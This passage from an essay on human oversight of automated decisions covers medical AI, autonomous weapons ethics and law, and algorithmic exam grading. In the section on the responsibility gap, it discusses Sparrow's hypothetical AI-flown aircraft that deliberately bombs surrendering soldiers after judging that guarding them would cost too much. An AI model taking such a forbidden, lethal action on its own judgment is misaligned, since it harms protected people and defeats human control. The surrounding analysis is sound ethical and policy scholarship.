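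It may also matter whether the person or the AI does the checking, because software does not get bored. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, published in 2025, clinicians made their own decisions and an AI system alerted some of them to possible mistakes. Independent doctors who rated the records found that clinicians with the alerts made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without. However, their patients did not report a significantly better recovery.

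The best evidence on health outcomes comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, an AI system sorted mammograms for reading by either one radiologist or two. Final results published in 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group with the usual two readers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so the trial supports using fewer doctors, not removing them entirely. Researchers also followed the women for two years after screening to count missed cancers, which they could not have found by measuring how often doctors and software agreed.

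### Losing the skill to oversee

A doctor may also become a worse judge of the AI the longer she works with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the first evidence of this from ordinary patient care. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

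Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), or about 60 fewer per 1,000 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed. The patients who had an ordinary colonoscopy in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the highlight and searched less actively without it, which might be easier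 to reverse than a loss of skill.

A doctor who oversees an AI has to notice what it missed, and for that she needs the skill she would have had without it. Working with the AI may erode the very skill a hospital relies on when it expects her to catch the AI's mistakes. Oversight aside, losing that skill might not matter to a patient whose doctor always has the AI switched on, since randomised trials have generally found that such systems help doctors detect more adenomas.

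Most of the rules described so far would not detect this. SB 1120 requires a licence and competence in the clinical issue, and Utah's agreement requires a licensed physician. A doctor who qualified in 2005 would satisfy both in 2035, even if she had spent nine of those years approving an AI's renewals and seldom decided one herself. Younger doctors may never acquire the skill if AI takes over the refills and routine scans they would have learned on. The problem will get worse as more doctors retire. An executive at Intermountain Health, one of Utah's large hospital groups, told KPCW that up to 40 per cent of today's providers will be gone by 2035 (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

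Hospitals could address this fairly cheaply by having each doctor work without the AI on a fixed share of cases and tracking her results, as the Polish centres did without intending to. Where working without the AI would put patients at a disadvantage, hospitals could test doctors on old cases with known outcomes instead. Utah could do the same for the doctors who check Doctronic's work, and include some invented requests with a dangerous drug interaction. A doctor who approved those would need retraining before reviewing more prescriptions.

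## Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, explains how such a weapon carries out a human decision to attack. The people who plan the attack do not specify exactly when and where the weapon will use force. Its sensors collect data about its surroundings, and its software compares the data with stored profiles of targets. A tank's profile might be the sound of its engine. If the profile describes a person, the weapon may kill someone whom no human chose.

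Huq, who otherwise trusts accurate machines, would keep them out of moral decisions, and whether to kill someone is the clearest moral decision anyone has proposed to give them. The decision is partly factual, because the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and an investigator can often establish afterwards which one a dead person was. But the laws also forbid attacks that harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Later events don't show whether a machine or a general got that judgment right, just as they don't show whether a prison sentence was the right length.

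### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court could fairly try instead.

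The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a weapon that learns from experience will sometimes do things its makers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander who sent the weapon out accepted a risk, like an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells land off target. But a shell does not choose where it lands, and the more freely a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish an officer for its choices. Putting the machine on trial makes sense only if it can suffer and punishing it wrongly would therefore be a serious injustice. But such a machine would count as a person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

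Sparrow holds that someone must be answerable for every death in war. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and the families of the dead cannot find out who is responsible or why they died. He therefore thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias had already named this kind of problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them but understand too little to be responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them kill, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive alone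 is negligent. On this view, the generals and ministers who field an unreliable weapon are to blame for what it does. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, likewise argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign the blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes even the claim that the robot itself could not be punished.

The charge of negligence is weaker against a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon. Here Simpson and Müller accept a smaller gap in responsibility, which they explain by comparing the weapon to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and a public inspector checks their work. If it collapses within those limits, somebody is at fault. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because a stronger bridge would have used money that people needed elsewhere. Similarly,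 a weapon might kill a civilian in circumstances that no reasonable engineer would have designed it to handle. The people who fielded it would still have to answer for the death, but they would not be blameworthy.

Simpson and Müller conclude that the important question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. One civilian death can't show whether a weapon meets that standard, just as one hallucinating patient can't show whether a malaria drug meets a standard that allows 1 in 1,000 patients to hallucinate. Governments would have to regulate the design and manufacture of these weapons and test them over many cases, which is a form of institutional oversight.

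The comparison with bridges is weakest on who sets the standard. People who drive across a bridge benefit from it and can vote against a government that builds bad ones, while a villager under a foreign army's drones has neither the benefit nor the vote. Simpson and Müller recognize that people may bear a risk without consenting to it or gaining from it, and they still think some autonomous weapons would treat them fairly. But the licensing authority would be on the army's own side, so it would have an interest in a lenient standard.

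### Soldiers' crimes and machines' motives

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). In Schieman's summary, soldiers frequently break the laws of war, so a robot need only do better than they do. Arkin relied mainly on a US Army medical survey from the Iraq War. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* uses the word "staggering" for both the number of war crimes that American troops admitted, or saw and did not report, and the troops' ignorance of what a war crime is. A robot does not get tired, angry or frightened, and it need not shoot first to protect itself.

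Like Lobel's figure for car crashes, the survey does not show that any machine does better, because it measured only the soldiers. Also, the usual alternative to an autonomous drone is a pilot some distance away, not a frightened infantryman. Rebera and Wood (2025) point to the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that soldiers' virtues still matter in this kind of war.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) accepts this stricter comparison. It argues that once an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as well as the average drone with a human in the loop, a state must deploy it to spare its own troops unnecessary lethal, moral and psychological risk. A drone pilot far from the front is in little physical danger, so in her case the argument depends mostly on sparing her the strain of killing people. That strain may also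 be one reason she checks again before she fires.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons even if they could perform as well as Arkin says. They first deny that a machine can exercise moral judgment. A program follows instructions, and philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy have argued that no list of rules captures what a good person sees in a situation. The legal scholar John Danaher replies in *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) that a machine could learn from sample cases, so nobody would need to write the rules down. His reply is much stronger now than in 2015, because language models, which also learn from examples, write moral advice that people rate above a philosopher's.

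Purves and colleagues' other argument applies however capable the machine is. They describe a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race, but who kills only soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill. His reasons make his actions seem wrong even though they are lawful. A machine does not hate anyone, but it has no moral reasons either, and Purves and colleagues liken it to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules without appreciating why killing matters. An army cannot screen out every sociopath, but deliberately sending large numbers of them to war would be harder to justify, and Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons resembles such a policy.

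How much motives should count is another question. Danaher supposes that a human soldier with sound moral judgment picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who still insists on using the soldier accepts 15 more wrong targets in every 100 for the sake of motives that the victims will never know about. Purves and colleagues claim that the lack of moral reasons always counts against an autonomous weapon, but they accept that significantly better moral performance could outweigh it. They also allow that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be better than an ordinary one.

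Because real soldiers often fall short of sound moral judgment, *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) prefers weapons that cannot act for a bad reason to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a good one. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the basis of this argument. Its author, Michael Robillard, explains in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that a weapon with reasons of its own would mean that strong AI had arrived, which would change far more than warfare. Otherwise there are "no killer robots, just us", and the reasons that count are those of the people who built and deployed the weapon.

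Danaher's example also leaves out how often an army would use each. A machine that is wrong a quarter as often still hits more wrong targets in total if it makes more than four times as many attacks. An army that no longer risks its own soldiers might well attack that much more. Huq's worry about cheap state action applies here too.

### Dignity

Others object that a machine's decision to kill a person violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog article from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), traces the claim to the philosopher Peter Asaro, Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings. According to Heyns (2017), these weapons are new because the people using them can be "psychologically" as well as physically absent, since the weapon fires somewhere else and some time after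 they activated it. The pilot of an armed drone is also physically absent when it fires, but she still makes the decision at that moment.

Campaigners have a tactical reason to prefer the argument from dignity. Many call for a ban because autonomous weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that, by this reasoning, the weapons would become acceptable once they could make that distinction. The argument from dignity would still apply even then.

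But older weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered as individuals, as when a gunner shells a trench ten miles away. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that prohibitionists have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always offends dignity. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity but are not unique in this, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

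Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to supply the missing feature. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, in a sort of contract between combatants, and that nobody can transfer this permission to attack to a machine, which cannot understand the value of a life. This would explain why a shell is different, since a gunner uses it to carry out his own choice of target. But the argument depends on a contract that no soldier has signed, and conscripts may not feel they gave up anything voluntarily. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also moved towards an objection based on respect, but conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics had admitted.

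The dignity argument is most convincing where a person would really have considered the target. Heyns stated it most strongly for policing, where an officer can talk to a suspect, see that he is frightened and wait. The argument has little force against a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Article 36 accordingly proposes a ban on weapons that target people, though it adds that such a ban would not deal with every concern. The argument also requires human operators to consider each target, which an officer who approves names from a list at a glance does not do.

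### The moral crumple zone

Both Sparrow's argument and the dignity argument seem to favour putting a person in the loop. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this can create a new injustice. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator may instead protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control.

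On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

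The investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation brings. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

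In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Vasquez had causal power because her brakes worked, but her job undermined her self-control, as overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles does in their example. Part of the blame therefore belongs to the people who designed the job, even though she could have done it better.

Military operators may have less control than Vasquez. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer displays other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. She decides whether to fire, but if an icon is wrong she may kill her own side, and it is unclear how far she is to blame. Suppose that software proposes 600 targets in an eight-hour shift and one officer must decide whether to approve each one, which gives her 48 seconds per target. If 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong and she catches a tenth of those errors, she will approve 27 wrongful attacks.

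An inquiry could easily find someone to blame for those 27 attacks. If a bar is meant only to ensure that someone is answerable, an army can comply by hiring someone to take the blame, and the responsibility gap will appear to have closed. The officials who set the pace of her work would be better protected than if they had used an openly autonomous weapon, because the inquiry could blame her instead of them. Green made a similar complaint about the Detroit police. Sparrow's argument therefore supports qualified oversight, in which the officer has the time, information and authority to judge each target. If an army cannot provide these, it is fairer to blame the commanders and ministers who fielded the system, as Simpson and Müller propose, than to blame her.

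### What American policy requires

The United States does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, classifies weapons by what the operator does rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (in the loop) | The operator | Choose each target or specific group of targets |
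| Human-supervised (on the loop) | The weapon | Watch, and stop an attack |
| Fully autonomous (out of the loop) | The weapon | Nothing further is necessary after activation |

All three types must be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The American government explained in 2018 that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it, and the weapon may then choose its own targets.

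One example is the ship's gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Normally an operator identifies each threat, but if too many arrive at once she can switch the gun to an automatic mode and stop it with an override. Few people object, because destroying a missile violates no one's dignity and a human could not react in time. Sparrow expects the need for speed to push other kinds of combat toward automation too. Radio links to a human operator are also easy to jam, so an army whose weapons can work without them has an advantage, and its rivals have a reason to build such weapons too.

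The directive relies mainly on institutional oversight. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the limits of time and place that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Developers must test it again if its behaviour changes, for instance through learning. Operators need training in its limitations and an interface they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives this because of urgent military need.

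This covers much of Green's first stage, and some of it is stricter than European rules on credit scoring. It lacks his second stage, because neither the public nor an elected body has to approve a weapon, and the people most at risk have no say. Congress has required notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, annual reports on approvals and deployments, so some elected politicians will at least learn about them.

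### Meaningful human control at the United Nations

Opponents of autonomous weapons have proposed a stricter standard, *meaningful human control*, under which a person must understand and be answerable for each use of force. According to Sharkey, nearly 4,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter in 2015 that used the phrase in calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on a precise definition.

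The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a munition that the US Air Force was developing in the 2000s, shows how the two standards differ. Sparrow reports that it would search an area of 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers, identify them and choose between three warhead settings. An officer who had tested the munition and knew that the area contained enemy launchers might satisfy the American directive by deciding to release it. Under meaningful human control, she would also need to know enough about what else was there to take responsibility for each explosion. If the munition hit a school bus that resembled a launcher, she would be responsible, and if she could not have known about the bus, she should not have released the weapon over so large an area. She could meet this stricter standard by choosing a smaller area, a shorter time and a target that is hard to confuse with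 anything else, and would not necessarily have to approve every shot.

States have discussed rules for weapons that select their own targets for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

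The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

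The mandate now requires the experts to produce a text, but the consensus rule will still apply when they finish. Russian procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions in Geneva, according to diplomats cited by InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is a precedent. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons that left out the countries building most of them would mainly bind states that already agreed with it.

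### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the absence of a treaty, the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to impose a limit by contract. While negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, it refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit on them was stricter than government policy.

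Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of certain military contracts. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), Anthropic was the first American company publicly designated under the statute he used, which protects military systems against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation that month, and on 27 August she ruled it "illegal and baseless". The Pentagon argued that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its views, and that a supplier's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation.

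That argument succeeded in a separate case about a different statute. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, explains that the statute in the California case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the statute in the Washington case covers any person able to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority accepted that software with built-in limits might not perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. Lin's order remained in effect after the ruling.

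Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not its suppliers, should decide how a country fights. By the same reasoning, the legislature should set the limit, but Congress has asked only for reports. A contractual ban is also easy to get around, since the government can buy from a competitor with fewer scruples.

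Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than the philosophers'. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, so its objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. A ban on *fully* autonomous weapons would also still let the military use Claude to propose targets for an officer to approve. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon continued to use Claude in support of its bombing campaign in Iran after the dispute began. Whether having an officer approve targets is any better than using an autonomous weapon depends on what the officer has time to check.

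### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone furthest in committing to human control over nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments disagree about much else in arms control, but each would be in danger if the other's software started a war by mistake.

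The joint statement is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it mentions only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind that decision. If an AI system reported incoming missiles, a president might have a few minutes to respond. A human would still make the final decision, as the statement requires, but the president would depend on the report as heavily as Sparrow's pilot depends on her icons.

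The statement is also a political commitment with no means of inspection. Inspectors can count missiles and dig up landmines, but a drone that waits for an officer's approval may be physically identical to one that does not, and its owner could change one into the other with a software update. Any treaty from the Geneva talks will be hard to verify for the same reason. Its inspectors would need records of who approved each attack, when, and on what information, and armies usually keep such records secret.

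## Exam grading and teaching

A pupil can lose her university place because of a wrong grade. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and on which universities base their offers. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's qualifications regulator, Ofqual, explains that pupils were instead to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual and the exam boards estimated these grades with a statistical formula.

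### How the formula set grades in 2020

For each subject, schools submitted the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked the pupils within each grade. *Process for awarding GCSEs*, a leaflet for schools, lists the other inputs to the calculation: previous national results in the subject, the school's own recent results, and how that year's pupils had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. In classes of more than 15, the formula used the teachers' ranking but not their grades.

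In simplified form, the share of a school's pupils who would get a particular grade was

*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of pupils at the school who got that grade in recent years. *q* is the share expected nationally from pupils with this year's GCSE results (GCSEs are the exams taken at 16), and *p* is the same expectation for the school's earlier pupils. *r* is the fraction of this year's pupils whose GCSE results were available. In effect, the school then assigned the resulting grades to its pupils in rank order, but had no say in how many of each grade there were.

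Suppose 20 pupils at a weak school take physics. In the past three years, 10 per cent of its physics pupils got a B and nobody got higher. This year the teachers rank one girl first and expect her to get an A*, the highest grade. If the class's overall GCSE results are like those of earlier classes, *q* equals *p*, and the school gets two Bs and nothing higher, so the girl gets a B.

Even with excellent GCSE results, she might not have received an A. If pupils with results like hers have a 40 per cent chance of an A or better nationally, and nobody else in this class or the earlier ones had any chance, her results raise the expected share of top grades in a class of 20 by 2 percentage points (0.4 divided by 20). That is 0.4 of a pupil, which rounds to zero. The full model had more steps, but a single outstanding pupil could change her school's results only slightly.

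Improving schools had a similar problem. Ofqual (2020) decided to ignore upward and downward trends because few schools' results moved steadily enough over three years to predict the next year's. That was probably right on average, but it could disadvantage a school that had just replaced a bad physics department.

If a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, they received their teachers' grades instead of the formula's. In classes of 6 to 15, the teachers' grades still had some influence. Fee-paying schools had more of these small classes, and teachers' grades were generally higher than the formula's, so this helped those schools. Their share of top grades rose by almost 5 percentage points on the previous year, compared with about 2 at comprehensive schools.

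### The reversal, and the teachers' grades

Before the results came out, Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) told schools that the regulator had tested different approaches and chosen the fairest and most accurate. Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. The formula had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual agreed to give each pupil the teachers' grade unless the formula's was higher.

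About 25 per cent of A-level grades in England were an A or A* in 2019. In 2020 the share was about 28 per cent under the formula and 38 per cent after the reversal. Pupils are very unlikely to have improved that much in a year when schools were closed for months.

Honest teachers could produce this result. If three pupils each have a 60 per cent chance of an A, a teacher can reasonably predict an A for each, but on average only 1.8 of the three would get one in an exam. Some schools were also more generous than others, which put pupils with cautious teachers at a disadvantage. There may have been social bias too. In 2016 the economist Gill Wyness found that most of the grades teachers predicted for university applicants were too high, but that able pupils from poor families were more likely than equally able richer ones to get a prediction that was too low.

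The formula was therefore unfair to the strong pupil at the weak school, and the teachers' grades were unfair to other people, including those who applied to university a year later, when the best courses had fewer places left. The formula kept the national distribution of grades steadier, but it could not recognise an exception, as the physics teacher could.

The 2020 model was ordinary statistics, not AI, and people took part in it. But the teachers made their judgments before the calculation, and Huq requires a human decision after it. Nobody was assigned to check whether the girl's B made sense. Ofqual did part of what Green wants from institutional oversight by consulting on the principles and testing several models. But it published the full technical account only on results day, too late for a school to work through an example like this one and complain.

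### Essay scoring in Texas

Texas uses software to score written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. A redesign in 2023 gave the tests six to seven times as many questions that pupils answer in their own words. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. According to the San Antonio Report, officials thought having people score everything would cost $15 million to $20 million. The results affect schools' public ratings, and high school students have to pass some of the tests to graduate.

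According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the agency trains its scoring software on answers that people have already scored, then tests it on new answers. The software must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and the spread of its scores must resemble theirs.

In the live test, the software first scores every answer in English, and at least a quarter of the answers then go to trained people. Some are sent to check the software's scoring. Others are sent because the software's estimate of its confidence is low, usually when an answer falls between two scores. The rest are sent because they are unusual, such as answers that are very short, copy text from the question, are written in another language, or use words that did not occur in the training answers. A person's score always replaces the software's.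 People score all the answers to the Spanish versions.

Sending unusual answers to human graders is sensible because a program trained on ordinary answers is most likely to misjudge a pupil who writes something original and good. The agency's own review, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the software did badly on the answers it had marked as low-confidence. This is reassuring because it means the confidence estimate identifies hard cases. Every question also met the agency's criteria on a random sample.

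The software can still score an answer wrongly with high confidence. Suppose people see 250 of every 1,000 answers and the software is wrong on 5 per cent of the other 750. About 38 pupils then have a wrong score that no person has looked at. The agency can use a random sample to estimate that number and decide whether to withdraw the software, but it can't work out from the sample which pupils they are.

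A pupil in that position depends on a rescore by a human. Only the school district can request one, and it has to pay a fee unless the score changes. After an early round of results, district leaders in San Antonio planned to examine answers that had received a zero. Dallas had about 4,600 answers rescored in 2024. Press reports at the time said that about 2,000 of them, or more than 40 per cent, received a higher score.

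The software was not necessarily wrong on 40 per cent of all answers. Dallas presumably chose answers whose scores looked too low, and a second human scorer would have raised some scores that a first human had given. If two people differed on 30 per cent of answers and the second gave the higher score in half of those cases, 15 per cent of a random batch would go up with no software involved. Still, so many increases in the selected batch show that checking was worthwhile for those pupils. Huq worried that appeals would go to people with money and education. In Dallas, they went to pupils whose district had staff to pick out the doubtful scores and a budget for the fees.

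### How often language models agree with markers

The software in Texas is trained on thousands of scored answers to the same question. A general language model can mark an answer from a set of instructions, which would make automated marking much cheaper to introduce. How closely its marks match those of human markers varies a great deal with the task.

Kathrin Seßler and colleagues (2025) had 37 teachers and five language models score 20 essays by German pupils aged about 13. The overall scores from the best model, OpenAI's o1, had a correlation of 0.74 with the teachers', where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The models tended to give higher scores than the teachers, and they judged language better than content. In a study of exams on a master's course, Jonas Flodén (2025) found that an early version of ChatGPT gave total scores within 10 per cent of the teacher's in 70 per cent of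 cases. But it gave the same grade in 30 per cent of cases and a neighbouring grade in another 45 per cent. Small differences in marks led to different grades because many students were close to a boundary. Both studies used models that have since been replaced several times, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Short factual answers are easier to mark. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on schoolchildren's answers to science and history questions, using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. GPT-4's kappa with human markers was 0.70, and two humans reached 0.75 with each other, so a school would have had nearly as much reason to object to a human marker's disagreements as to GPT-4's. The e-Assessment Association, an industry body, makes a larger claim for recent practice. Its *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project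 with more than 91 per cent agreement with carefully checked marks on tens of thousands of answers, but doesn't name the project or give the number of marks available. On a one-mark question that 91 per cent of pupils answer correctly, a program that gave every pupil the mark would also reach 91 per cent agreement.

Human markers can disagree widely on essays. Ofqual estimated in 2018 that candidates received the grade a senior examiner's marks would have produced about 96 per cent of the time in mathematics, but only about 52 per cent of the time in the combined A-level in English language and literature. Even a perfect marker would often seem wrong in English if the benchmark were one ordinary examiner's mark. A fair test needs a panel's agreed mark as the standard, and should also report how far single examiners depart from it.

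In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) argues that agreement with examiners is not enough, because a marker must also reward the right things. Long essays tend to be better than short ones, so a program that marked mainly on length could agree well with examiners at first. Once pupils found out, they would pad their essays and the agreement would fall. Williamson also notes that a program with a high average performance can still do worse for some groups of pupils, and that a language model may mark the same answer differently on different occasions. She finds no general case yet for AI marking in important exams and wants evidence for each qualification.

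### Who may mark and who may teach

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules call for human judgment in marking and that AI may be biased, inaccurate or unable to show how it arrived at a mark. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from an awarding body, attributes the need for human judgment to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person". Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of the deaf, reports Ofqual's assurance that the approach has not changed.

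The 2024 policy defines AI narrowly, as systems that adapt beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a person. It excludes computer marking that follows fixed rules set by experts. The 2020 formula would probably not count as AI, so a rule against using AI as the sole marker might not have prevented its use.

A stricter rule applies to coursework that teachers mark themselves. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), guidance from JCQ, which represents the main exam boards, lets schools use AI to help with marking. But a person must read all of the work, decide what mark it deserves regardless of what the AI suggested, and take responsibility for that mark. This is one of the clearest descriptions of an overseer's task in any field, and unlike SB 947, it does not let the overseer merely corroborate a result. However, it does not stop a teacher from looking at the AI's mark first, which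 the hiring and medical experiments suggest would influence her. A teacher who follows the rule also saves little time, because most of the time spent marking an essay goes into reading it, so a busy teacher has a reason to skim.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) objects that language models lack true understanding and that even experts can't explain how they produce a particular mark. But examiners can't always explain a mark either, and a pupil cares more about whether the mark is right than about whether the marker understood her. A stronger objection concerns appeals. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's head, told MPs in January 2026 that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). At present a reviewer in England changes a mark only if it was an error, not because she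 would have been a little more generous. That rule respects the first examiner's academic judgment. If software gave the first mark, it is unclear whether there is any such judgment to respect, and England might have to re-mark the work from scratch for anyone who asked.

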